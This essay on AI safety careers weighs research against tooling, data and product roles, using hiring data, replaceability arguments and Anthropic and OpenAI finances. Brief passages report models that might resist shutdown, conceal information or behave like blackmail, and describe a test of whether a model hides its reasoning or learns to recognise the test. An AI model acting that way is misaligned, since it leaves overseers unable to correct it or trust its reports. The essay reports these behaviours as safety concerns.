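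The most detailed count of lab jobs is Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), which covers three years of AI safety and security advertisements from the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. The board labels each advertisement with the main skills the job requires. Of 645 advertisements from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, 48.7% were labelled with information security, 39.2% with software engineering and 37.1% with research. Both research and software engineering appeared on 17.2%.

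The high figure for security partly reflects the choice of advertisements, since the board lists AI security jobs alongside safety jobs. But it fits with Karnofsky's account of what happened when Anthropic adopted its policy on the safeguards that more capable models would need. The security team replied that it couldn't meet the requirements without more staff, and the company provided the staff. A written requirement with too few people to meet it is better evidence of a bottleneck than a general remark that engineers are hard to find.

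All of these are employers' accounts, and many come from people who were recruiting at the time. A job can be hard to fill because few people have the skill, because the pay is low, or because the employer is very selective, but none of these reasons means that one more person would add the most there. The number of advertisements doesn't show how valuable the jobs are either. Zurek points out that many jobs never appear on the board and that one advertisement may cover several positions. The shift from engineers in 2021 to experimenters in 2024 and supervisors in 2025 could mean that the bottleneck moved as labs hired, or only that different people were answering different questions.

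### Getting safety measures into a working model

In December 2025, Shah told 80,000 Hours that over the previous year or two his team at Google DeepMind had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. The team already had plenty of ideas, so he now put more weight on software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

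Shah attributes this to how a company builds a model. Google DeepMind has to produce one set of weights, the numbers that determine how its model Gemini behaves, and Gemini has to follow instructions, speak many languages, answer quickly and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements. In the extracts that the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, published with his summary, Shah says a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect any of the others. Somebody has to look for those effects, fix them, and persuade busy colleagues in other departments that the change won't hurt their part of the model.

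For work of this kind, the break-even rule applies to the number of findings the company uses. Suppose nine researchers produce nine useful findings a year, and three of them reach the model that customers use. If one researcher moves to implementation, the team produces only eight findings, so the move helps only if the share that the company adopts rises from a third to more than 37.5%. If the team has a backlog of good ideas, as Shah says his does, losing one finding may not matter for some time.

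But a team can be short of something other than implementers. Shah also told Wiblin that a company can make only a few safety changes at a time, because each takes so long. Another implementer will help if the delay comes from a shortage of people to write and test the changes, but her work will have to wait if the delay comes from the schedule of training runs or a limit on how many changes other departments will accept before a launch. A researcher considering such a post should ask for an example of a finished safety measure that the company hasn't adopted, and ask what is delaying it.

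She may not be the right person for it either. According to MATS, frontier labs fill implementation posts largely with senior software engineers they already employ, so someone with a doctorate and two years of research may not be able to relieve a shortage of such engineers. Shah still wants implementers with conceptual ability and research judgement, because they have to build tests that show whether a measure works. Building those tests might suit a researcher better than writing the production code.

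A researcher can also do some of this work without changing jobs. For outside researchers who want companies to use their results, Shah recommends trying the simplest method first and measuring how much computing power and delay it adds, as well as whether it solves the problem. Companies can adopt data sets, tests and monitoring programs fairly easily, but a method that reads the model's internal workings and also changes the software around it is much harder to adopt because it involves many teams. If she chooses her methods with this in mind, the team may need fewer people to implement them.

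### Data work and errors that surface late

An error in the data can waste more time than broken software, because it can spoil months of work before anyone notices. The best-known study of this problem is *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). In mid-2020 the researchers interviewed 53 people who were building AI systems in India, the United States and several African countries, for purposes such as diagnosing cancer, assessing loans and catching poachers.

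The team gave the name "data cascades" to problems that start in the data and cause growing damage later. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The causes overlapped:

| Cause of the problem | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Conditions in the real world differed from the training data or changed | 54.7% |
| Developers knew too little about the subject | 43.4% |
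| The people collecting the data had different incentives from the developers | 32.1% |
| Organisations documented their data badly | 20.8% |

Developers trained one model for detecting eye disease on clean images, and it failed on real images with specks of dust. Collaborators on a medical robotics project changed the format of the data without understanding what it was for, and the project lost four months of data. Some problems took two or three years to appear. The remedies could be simple. A team working on fish farming saved a large part of its data because its careful field notes recorded when people had stopped for lunch. Sambasivan and colleagues concluded that early action could often have prevented the damage, but that developers neglected data work, partly because it earns less credit than building models.

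Such errors can justify a data role even when it saves nobody any time. Suppose flawed data makes 30% of projects worthless in a team of nine researchers. The team then produces the equivalent of 6.3 researchers' valid work. If one of them moves to checking data and the failure rate drops to 10%, the other eight produce 7.2. If the failure rate had started at 10%, even a perfect data checker would have lowered the total slightly, from 8.1 to 8.

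The study doesn't give the failure rates needed for this calculation. The 92% is the share of interviewees who remembered at least one problem, not the share of projects that failed. The interviewers found participants partly through professional networks and personal contacts, and had no comparison group of projects that had invested more in data. They also didn't set out to study frontier labs. A team that trains a language model on text doesn't have to worry about dust on a camera, but it might have to worry about missing documentation and ignorance of the subject.

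Later work suggests that language model developers have similar trouble. In *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (2024), participants unanimously named data quality as their biggest challenge, yet they relied largely on intuition to judge it. Model developers said they didn't look at the training data unless the model did something surprising. A safety team that works this way would tend to miss errors that produce the result it expects, which should worry a researcher testing a hypothesis.

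Labs don't seem to be advertising many jobs to fix this. Only 2.3% of the advertisements Zurek counted, across all kinds of organisation, had data among the main skills. She infers that demand for data skills is low. The figure could equally mean that employers undervalue the work, as the 2020 interviews suggest, or that they buy some of it from outside suppliers and give the rest to people with other job titles. A team can get better evidence by counting how many of its last ten failed or withdrawn results were caused by problems in the data.

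AI systems now do some of the checking. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. One of them, an engineer, had to check labels on three-dimensional laser scans of roads. Simple scripts missed misplaced lane markings, and there were too many scans for people to check them all. His team trained a model on the labelled scans and ran it over the whole set. Where the model's prediction differed greatly from the label, they assumed the label was probably wrong and redid it.

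The method finds errors on a scale that people can't match, but the model has learned from labels of the same kind, so if every labeller makes the same mistake, the model learns it too and doesn't flag it. Several practitioners insisted on keeping people in the process for this reason. In some organisations, different teams owned the data, the models and the individual checks, and nobody was responsible for tracing an error from one to the next. Nine of the 16 interviewees worked on cars and other safety-critical systems and only a few on general-purpose models, so the study is useful for identifying what can go wrong in a lab, but not for estimating how often.

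These interviews suggest that data posts are changing. A model can read every sample, so a person adds more by working out which errors the model would never flag and collecting fresh examples to test for them, which the model can't yet do reliably for itself. That work is close to designing an experiment, so a researcher who takes a data post may give up less of her usual work than the job title implies.

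### When AI writes the code

Amdahl's law also applies to AI that writes software. Suppose researchers spend half their time programming and AI makes that half ten times faster. A 100-day project then takes 55 days, including five days of programming. An engineer who doubled the speed of programming again would save two and a half days, a gain of less than 5%. Researchers spend most of the other 50 days choosing questions, interpreting results, checking the work and waiting for machines, so a new tool would have to speed up one of these to have much effect.

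When MATS interviewed hiring managers at the end of 2025, certain teams at frontier labs said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were starting to let AI systems write whole features on their own. Senior engineers got far more out of these systems than junior ones did. They noticed bad designs and told the AI how to correct them, while junior engineers often accepted the result and left code that somebody had to rewrite. The interviewees expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, and more for people with good research judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

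Ryan Kidd of MATS takes a slightly different view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He says that demand for Iterators is starting to change, partly because AI programming tools reduce the engineering skill needed to succeed in research. The two accounts are compatible. A researcher can now write an experiment that she'd once have needed an engineer for, so an engineer whose main skill was writing such code has less to offer. When MATS held its interviews, maintaining a large system that many people depend on still took experience. The tools have improved since then, and a forecast from 2025 may not hold in 2027.

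The researcher's manager may therefore be asking for too much of her time. If AI tools let her rebuild the software in three months instead of a year, and all nine team members again become 5% more productive, the team recovers the lost research time in under seven months. But if she lacks the engineering judgement to spot a bad design, she may finish in three months and leave a colleague to spend a year repairing the software. The team could test her judgement by having her rebuild one part first and asking a senior engineer to review it.

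Faster technical work may also make governance the bottleneck. Shah told Wiblin that he expected AI to speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research, because the two seem so similar, but that he was less confident about government and regulation, which require other skills. People who work on policy may also be slower to use AI. Shah said that finding ways to speed up governance is one of two things he would do if he had to change careers. If he is right, an extra engineer or researcher in a lab could become less valuable than someone working on governance.

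### Working alongside an AI that is better at everything

People can have a comparative advantage even if AI surpasses them at every task. Suppose a team's AI system can write 20 pieces of code or check five in an hour, while a person can write one or check one. The system gives up writing four pieces for each one it checks, while a person gives up writing only one. People therefore have the comparative advantage in checking, although the system checks five times as fast.

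Now suppose the team can afford ten hours of the system's time a day and uses only code that has been checked. Working alone, the system can produce at most 40 checked pieces a day, by writing for two hours and checking for eight. The staff have ten hours a day between them. The best total rises to 42 if they write code and to 48 if they check it. They add four times as much by checking, where the system's lead over them is smaller.

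This depends on AI capacity being scarce. When a person makes a check, the system is free to do something else. But if the lab gave the team as much capacity as it wanted at no cost, the system could write and check everything, and the staff would add nothing. AI capacity can move to where people want it much more easily than Ricardo's weavers could move to Portugal, but it runs on limited chips and electricity that other teams also want.

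Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that a person's work is worth much. In this example, two more hours of the system's time would raise the total from 40 to 48, the same gain as the staff's ten hours of checking. If an hour of the system costs $20, those ten hours of checking are worth $40, or $4 an hour. The staff still have a comparative advantage in checking, but the lab would save money by laying them off and buying more computing power.

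The practitioners whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed had found that a check by a person and a check by the system often aren't interchangeable, because a model that learned from flawed data can approve the same flaws when it checks. The reasoning so far has ignored this difference. If a model wrote the code for a safety experiment and another model with similar training approved it, both might overlook the same mistake. A person who would catch it adds something that two more hours of the system would not, however cheap those hours become.

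## Who would fill the post otherwise

If better software would save a team more research time than another researcher could add, the team needs somebody to build it. That alone doesn't give a particular researcher a reason to take the job, because someone else may be able to do it.

### Necessary roles and necessary people

A person can be unnecessary in a necessary role, because the team might lose a great deal by leaving the role empty but little by giving it to the next-best candidate. Suppose a team would produce 14 units of research a year with the best candidate in its tooling post, 13 with the next-best and 4 with nobody. Filling the post is worth about 10 units, but the best candidate adds only 1 by taking it. If another team has a data post worth 3 units that nobody else could fill, that candidate would add more there, even though the post itself matters less.

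Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved most of the same patients, so her taking the job probably saved far fewer than 100 lives.

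This shows that her effect is smaller than it looks, but not by how much. 80,000 Hours points out that the hospital might fail to find anyone else at the same salary, and then she isn't replaceable at all. If she was the top candidate, the next one might be much worse. And the surgeon who misses out may do some good elsewhere.

### Following everyone who moves

Counting that last effect requires following each person to the job they end up in. Suppose Mia could take a research post, where she would produce 10, or a tooling post, where she would produce 8 (the numbers are invented). Nick is the runner-up for the research post, and Olga is the only other candidate for tooling. Whoever misses out takes a job elsewhere.

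| | Mia takes research | Mia takes tooling |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 10 | 8 |
| Nick | 4 (outside job) | 9 (research) |
| Olga | 3 (tooling) | 1 (outside job) |
| Total | 17 | 18 |

Mia should take the tooling post, but the margin is small. Nick is nearly as good at research as she is, and Olga is much worse than her at tooling. If Nick produced only 6 in research, the total with Mia in tooling would fall to 15, and she should do research instead. The two options are equal if he produces 8.

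The value Mia adds in a post is her advantage over the person she would replace, plus the value of the job that person would do instead. She is 1 better than Nick at research and 5 better than Olga at tooling. Taking the research post would free Nick for a job worth 4, and taking the tooling post would free Olga for a job worth 1. Mia therefore adds 5 in research and 6 in tooling. If Nick's outside job were worth 6 instead of 4, the total value would be 19 with Mia in research and 18 with her in tooling, but comparing her only with the person she would replace would still favour tooling.

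Nick's outside job may have a runner-up too. If someone worth 3 would fill it when Nick doesn't, and would otherwise do nothing useful, Nick adds only 1 by taking it, and Mia's lead in tooling grows from 1 to 4. Nobody can trace a chain of replacements very far, so it usually has to end in a guess.

The guess should probably be low for many runners-up. *More sharing of top candidates*, a memo for people who run effective altruism organisations, describes referring strong finalists to other employers as an underused practice. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* thought that some capable applicants eventually give up and find work in other fields. If Nick did so and his new job were worth nothing to safety, the total with Mia in the research post would be only 13.

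### Whether anyone is displaced at all

The example also assumes that the lab has exactly one research post. *Slot hiring vs bar hiring*, from a management blog, calls this "slot hiring", in which an organisation decides how many people it wants and, if the best candidate declines, offers the post to the next. In "bar hiring", it sets a standard and hires everyone who meets it.

If the lab hires everyone who meets a set standard and Nick meets it, Mia doesn't displace him. They can both do research while Olga does tooling, and if a second researcher is as useful as the first, the total is 10 + 9 + 3 = 22. Mia should then stay in research. Even with diminishing returns, she should stay if Nick adds more than 5 alongside her.

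Kuhn says in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms hire this way, including the trading firm Jane Street, which hires as many qualified people as it can find. But if many good applicants arrive at once, the organisation runs short of managers or money and has to raise its hiring bar, so each person it hires makes it slightly harder for the next to get in. Shah's warning that his team could grow too fast suggests that even a well-funded lab team has such a limit.

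The researcher with the broken software may also find that nobody takes over her research. Her manager wants her for a year, and he may struggle to hire a good researcher for so short a time. If Mia moved to tooling and the lab left the research post empty, Nick and Olga would both take their outside jobs and the total would be 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, well below the 17 she could achieve by staying. A manager who says that the research "can wait" may be right, but he is also saying that nobody will replace the researcher.

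### Questions for the hiring manager

In 80,000 Hours' article on comparative advantage, Todd suggests that a candidate ask the employer how much impact she would have in the role, how much the other candidates would have, and what they would do if they didn't get it. As a first pass, he recommends the role in which she is furthest ahead of the next-best person. The other candidates' alternatives can then change the ranking, as they do when Nick's outside job is worth 6.

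He also suggests asking what donation would be worth as much as the hire. Suppose a non-profit's director would be equally happy to employ Mia or to receive $300,000 a year from her, and would value Nick at $250,000. If Mia turns the job down and Nick takes it, the director loses $50,000 worth of work a year. If Nick also declines and the post stays empty, the loss is the full $300,000. A frontier lab has little use for a donation from its staff, but a manager there could say how much of the team's computing budget he would give up to hire Mia instead of the next candidate.

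A researcher considering a move inside the company can ask the manager who else he has considered, what that person would stop doing, who will run her experiments, and whether he has asked them yet. A manager can usually answer these questions better than he can quantify anyone's impact.

His answers still deserve some suspicion, because he wants her to say yes and may not know what an outside candidate would do instead. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* argues that employers should consider this when hiring, since someone who cares about doing good would probably do something valuable elsewhere. But candidates may not give a full answer when asked, because anyone who wants the job has a reason to play down her alternatives.

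Even an honest manager may misjudge the candidates. MATS (2026) compared information from the applications of people it admitted with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three successive cohorts, this information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in, but across three cohorts they had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. These figures probably understate what selection achieves, because nobody rated the applicants MATS rejected. But they suggest that among candidates good enough to get in, rank isn't a very good predictor of performance.

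Scoring errors make the top candidate look harder to replace than she is. The highest score is often too high, so the true gap between first and second tends to be smaller than the measured one. If Mia's manager scores Nick at 6 when he should be a 9, she will stay in research when she should have moved.

Employers' behaviour after suddenly losing a worker is better evidence of how replaceable the worker was than employers' opinions are. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) studied 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. The remaining colleagues' wages rose on average, mainly among those in the same occupation, and they became more likely to stay at the firm. Their pay should have changed little if firms could easily hire an equivalent person, so the researchers infer that replacing an established worker is expensive. An earlier version by Jäger and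 Heining reported higher replacement costs where the market for the skill was thin or the work was specialised. When a highly skilled or specialised worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, as one would expect if they had depended on that worker.

The study covers German firms in general, not AI labs specifically, and workers who died couldn't hand over their work. But it concerns people already in their jobs, like the researcher, who has been in hers for two years. She might be harder to replace than an applicant who declines a lab's offer.

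### How many people apply

Research fellowships provide the best figures on supply. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers its summer 2026 cohort:

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share receiving an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
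| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
| Everyone | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants could choose more than one track, so the rows overlap, and some of the six offers in compute infrastructure may have gone to people who mainly wanted other work. Compute infrastructure is the track closest to tooling, and it had the fewest applicants and the lowest offer rate. But it is still part of a research fellowship, and the number of offers depends on how many mentors want a fellow as well as on how good the applicants are.

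Other programmes seem to be more selective. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, based on its author's then-unpublished research. The post forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026. MATS alone had 98 fellows in its *Summer 2025* cohort and has since moved to three cohorts a year.

Low acceptance rates exaggerate the surplus of people, because one person can apply to many programs. If the same 1,000 people apply to ten fellowships with 30 places each, each fellowship accepts only 3% of its applicants, but together they have room for 30%. Someone who finishes a fellowship also isn't necessarily a substitute for a researcher with two years in a lab, especially while employers are short of people who can supervise others.

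Figures for supporting roles are much harder to find. In October 2025, a former researcher argued on the EA Forum that jobs such as programme and research management attract far fewer applicants than research does. The post gave no numbers, and two readers asked for them. One of them suspected that the competition might be just as strong, since people without a technical background can also apply. The commenter who worried about discouraged applicants mentioned 300 to 500 people per position, but this was a supposition, and the comment didn't specify which positions. No lab appears to publish how many people apply for its tooling, data or operations jobs.

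Job requirements offer some indirect evidence of who else might fill a post. Anthropic's Research Tools post is open to engineers who have never done research, so a safety researcher who applies is competing with much of the software industry. Employers also fill operations posts from outside the field. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an announcement for a panel discussion, introduces Joping Chai, who manages people and operations at the safety organisation Apollo Research and previously worked in consulting, online retail and Singapore's public service.

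Outsiders may find it hard to be considered for a post at a lab. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as operations, law and technology, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Labs may therefore never consider many capable people. A manager who has looked only among his own researchers could find a better next-best candidate by advertising.

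### What a long list of applicants proves

Even when hundreds of people apply, how easily the best applicant can be replaced depends on how unequal the applicants are. Wiblin found this in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) by using a spreadsheet to draw imaginary applicants at random and measure the gap between the best and the second best.

When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrank as more people applied and settled at about 0.3 standard deviations. He then tried a log-normal distribution, which is closer to how income is distributed, with most people fairly low and a few far above them, and the gap grew as more people applied. A larger pool contains more people who are nearly as good as the leader, but it is also more likely to include someone exceptional, and in his model the second effect was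 stronger.

The gap between candidates matters less for someone who only just gets in. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was a twentieth of the gap between the top two. If a lab makes offers to the top ten and any of them declines, the eleventh gets the place. The strongest candidate is therefore hard to replace, but the lab loses almost nothing if the tenth declines.

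Wiblin didn't know which distribution was closer to the truth. He had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, but suspected much larger differences in creative work such as academic research. The people who apply may also be more alike than people in general, because hopeless candidates don't bother and the most talented look for something more senior. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants but few suitable ones, which often leaves a significant gap between the top two. If Wiblin is right about research, an outstanding researcher may be harder to replace in research than in a supporting job with well-defined tasks, and she should want strong evidence about the runner-up before she leaves.

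### When safety training helps in a supporting role

A researcher could be hard to replace in tooling or data work because of her judgement about what the team should measure. Suppose a tooling engineer maintains a test of whether a model conceals its reasoning. The test gives the model a hint and counts how often the model uses the hint without mentioning it. After a change in training, the figure falls from 30% to 5%. Someone without a background in safety might record an improvement and move on. A researcher who has studied concealment would want to know whether the model has become more open, has stopped using the hint, or has learned to recognise the test. She would try hints in a new form before believing the result.

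It also takes judgement to decide which examples belong in a data set, or whether a filter that performs well on old attacks will stop new ones. An engineer without that judgement can build exactly what the team asked for and still lead everyone to a false result more quickly.

A safety researcher's training adds little to some supporting work. If the software that starts experiments keeps crashing, any good engineer can tell whether a fix has worked. Negotiating with a data supplier, scheduling a launch and moving a classifier to faster machines mostly call for experience that she doesn't have. If a competent outsider could check the finished work against a written description, the team should probably hire the outsider. The team has more reason to want a researcher when writing the description is the hard part.

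Many posts mix the two, and the team may be able to use her judgement without moving her. Suppose she produces 10 in research and an experienced engineer with no safety background produces 6 in the tooling post, because some of what he builds measures the wrong thing. If she spends half a day a week advising him, instead of a year in the post herself, her output falls to 9 and his rises to 8, so the total goes from 16 to 17.

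Her training also has to be rare among the people who would otherwise get the job. If every candidate for a data post on a safety team has done a safety fellowship, hers doesn't set her apart, and the number of such candidates is growing. She may be harder to replace in jobs that other researchers avoid. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* mentions work that carries little prestige, pays badly or has high turnover. Data checking may well be work of this kind, since developers told Sambasivan and colleagues that it earns little credit.

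### Replaceability as an excuse for harmful work

People also use replaceability to defend jobs that they think may do harm. They argue that if a researcher turned down a post that made dangerous models more capable, someone else would take it and the models would be just as capable. The argument is meant to work whether or not the job does harm.

80,000 Hours rejects, in most cases, the argument that taking a harmful job does little damage because someone else would fill it anyway. If a candidate's replacement would do half as much harm as she would, her taking the job still adds the other half, which is a great deal when the job is very harmful. In its guide to working at frontier labs, 80,000 Hours adds that a job offer is a reason to think she would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. The labs' high salaries and fast hiring suggest that they are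 short of talent, so an extra recruit probably increases how much work they get done. A lab that hires everyone who meets its standard might employ both her and the supposed replacement.

There is also a moral objection to doing harmful work on the grounds that someone else would do it otherwise. 80,000 Hours compares this to shooting someone whom a hitman is about to shoot anyway, which most moral theories that don't judge acts purely by their results would still condemn. Harmful work may also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same. 80,000 Hours had once used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs, and had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact was typically close to zero. It apologised in 2015, partly because it feared this had also put people off valuable jobs.

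A defender can reply that the hitman comparison is unfair to someone who takes a lab job to make the lab safer, because if the work will happen regardless, it might be better for a careful person to do it. That argument is reasonable, but it requires her to subtract what her replacement would do from both the good and the harm. Suppose the job does 30 units of good and 20 of harm, and her replacement would do nine-tenths of each. By taking the job, she adds 3 units of good and 2 of harm, for a net gain of 1. If she counts all 30 units of good but only 2 of harm, she gets 28. To claim a net gain of more than 1, she needs evidence that her replacement would do the harmful part about as well as she would and the useful part much worse.

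## Whether product work pays for safety research

The director who offered the researcher a year on the product would probably tell her that the product pays for her team. If that's true, she could give up a year of her own research and still leave the company doing more of it. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some valuable safety research needs a frontier lab's models, computing power and money.
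2. Product revenue supplies these, and investors wouldn't supply them without it.
3. Part of each extra dollar the company earns reaches safety research.
4. The researcher would bring in revenue that whoever else took the job would not.

The argument fails if any one of these four claims is false. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and thinks they are independent, should be only 41% sure that all are true. The amounts matter too, since a very small share of a small sum wouldn't pay for much research.

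### Research that needs a frontier lab

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build frontier models, and gives four reasons for doing safety research on them. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to know how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from them.

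Later events support the first of these reasons. In 2023 Anthropic expected some problems to arise only once systems could deceive people. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that by October 2026 the company was warning investors that its models might resist shutdown, conceal information or behave in ways resembling blackmail. Researchers with only the small models of 2023 would have struggled to study these behaviors.

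But researchers who need a frontier model don't always need a job at the lab that built it. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its safety work from inside the company. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these organisations can use unreleased models, source code and training data where an assessment requires it. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months.

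Outside assessors still have much less access than an employee does. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that only two of the four assessing organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

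The first premise is therefore true of some research. Someone who studies how a model learns to conceal its reasoning during training needs to be inside a lab or have unusually good access to one, but this isn't necessary for experiments that would work as well on a smaller model.

Anthropic still presents safety research as central. After its shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep investing in the research and said that the hardest safety work lay ahead. He added that a stronger financial position strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But the company's legal purpose is wider than research. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company to future shareholders, defines its public benefit as the responsible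 development of advanced AI, which it must balance against shareholders' financial interests. So the researcher can't assume that the company sells products only to pay for safety work.

### Customers' money and investors' money

Anthropic's accounts show how quickly customers took over from investors in paying its costs. The revenue and losses below are the company's own figures, as given in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the last column is calculated from them.

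| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |

Anthropic's revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to the company filing cited in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

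Outsiders can't do the same calculation for OpenAI because it hasn't published a prospectus. Saini and Wang report that it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out a listing that year, citing safety concerns.

Investors funded Anthropic before it had much revenue. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of selling it, and its revenue for the whole of 2023 was only $41 million. But those investors presumably hoped for sales later, and they were funding a much smaller company. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was about $8.9 billion, and it's hard to imagine investors paying that every six months to a company with no prospect of earning it back.

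So the second premise is probably true of product revenue as a whole. It is harder to defend for the revenue one more person would add, which is what the researcher's decision affects.

### One more product worker at a well-funded lab

Anthropic has so much money that it doesn't depend on one more product worker. It had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The share sale in November brought in about $79 billion more, and investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. An engineer who earns the company an extra $2 million adds about one part in 100,000 to the combined $210 billion. A shortage of money therefore wouldn't explain why the safety team couldn't get another $1 million.

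A defender of product work can point out that most of the cash is already committed. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026, which was about $46 billion. The company does need its revenue to keep growing, and a large cash balance today doesn't show that it will have money to spare in 2029.

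More demand may not produce more revenue, however. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. An engineer who attracts new users to a product that's short of capacity may add very little revenue. One who halves the computing needed to answer a question lets the company answer twice as many questions with the same machines. The researcher should ask the director which kind of work he has in mind.

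In the short run, sales can take computing power away from research, because Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool. After paying for the computing that serves its customers, it keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue as gross profit. To make $2 million in gross profit, it has to sell about $2.35 million of service, which uses about $350,000 of computing. If every machine is busy, that computing has to come from other work. If a tenth of it comes from safety experiments, safety research loses $35,000 of computing immediately. It may wait some time for anything the profit buys, since Anthropic has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

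### The share that reaches safety research

The relevant figure is the marginal share, the part of the *next* dollar that goes to safety research. Suppose a lab spends $500 million of its $10 billion budget, or 5%, on safety research. It then earns another $1 billion and spends all of it on chips to train a larger model. None of the extra money goes to safety research, even though safety's average share falls only slightly, to 4.5%.

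Anthropic's prospectus doesn't show how much of the company's money goes to safety research. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. That figure includes both work that makes models more capable and work that makes them safer, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

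A published share would also depend on what the company counted. In 2023 Anthropic divided its research into three kinds: capabilities research, "alignment capabilities" research, which develops ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which tests whether those methods work. The company noted that people disagree about whether one alignment method, training a model on human ratings of its answers, counts as safety research, because it also makes the product more valuable. Anthropic thinks it does. A lab with 60 researchers in capabilities, 25 in alignment capabilities and 15 in alignment science could truthfully report that 40% of its researchers work on safety, but a critic who counted only alignment science would put the figure at 15%.

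Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% figure OpenAI gave in 2026 was for the extra computing needed to monitor its most capable models while they run. It was not a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. The computing needed grows automatically as people use the monitored models more, so some spending on safety does rise with sales. But that money pays for checking what the models do, and the researcher's team might get none of it.

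Amodei said after the listing that Anthropic would need to direct its talent towards checking that its systems are safe "even more so than it has already". If the company does this, safety could get a larger share of new money than it has of past spending. He didn't give a number, and the best-known case of a lab giving one ended badly.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, wrote that OpenAI would fold the team into broader research efforts.

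Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the Superalignment team had never received close to that amount, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set computing budgets each quarter, and the team's was far below 20%. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that Mira Murati, chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage had stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

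OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment. When Leike resigned, he complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that products had taken priority over safety. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to him publicly. They thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They also described a shift toward much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future models safe. In the remarks Kahn quotes, they didn't say whether the company had kept its promise.

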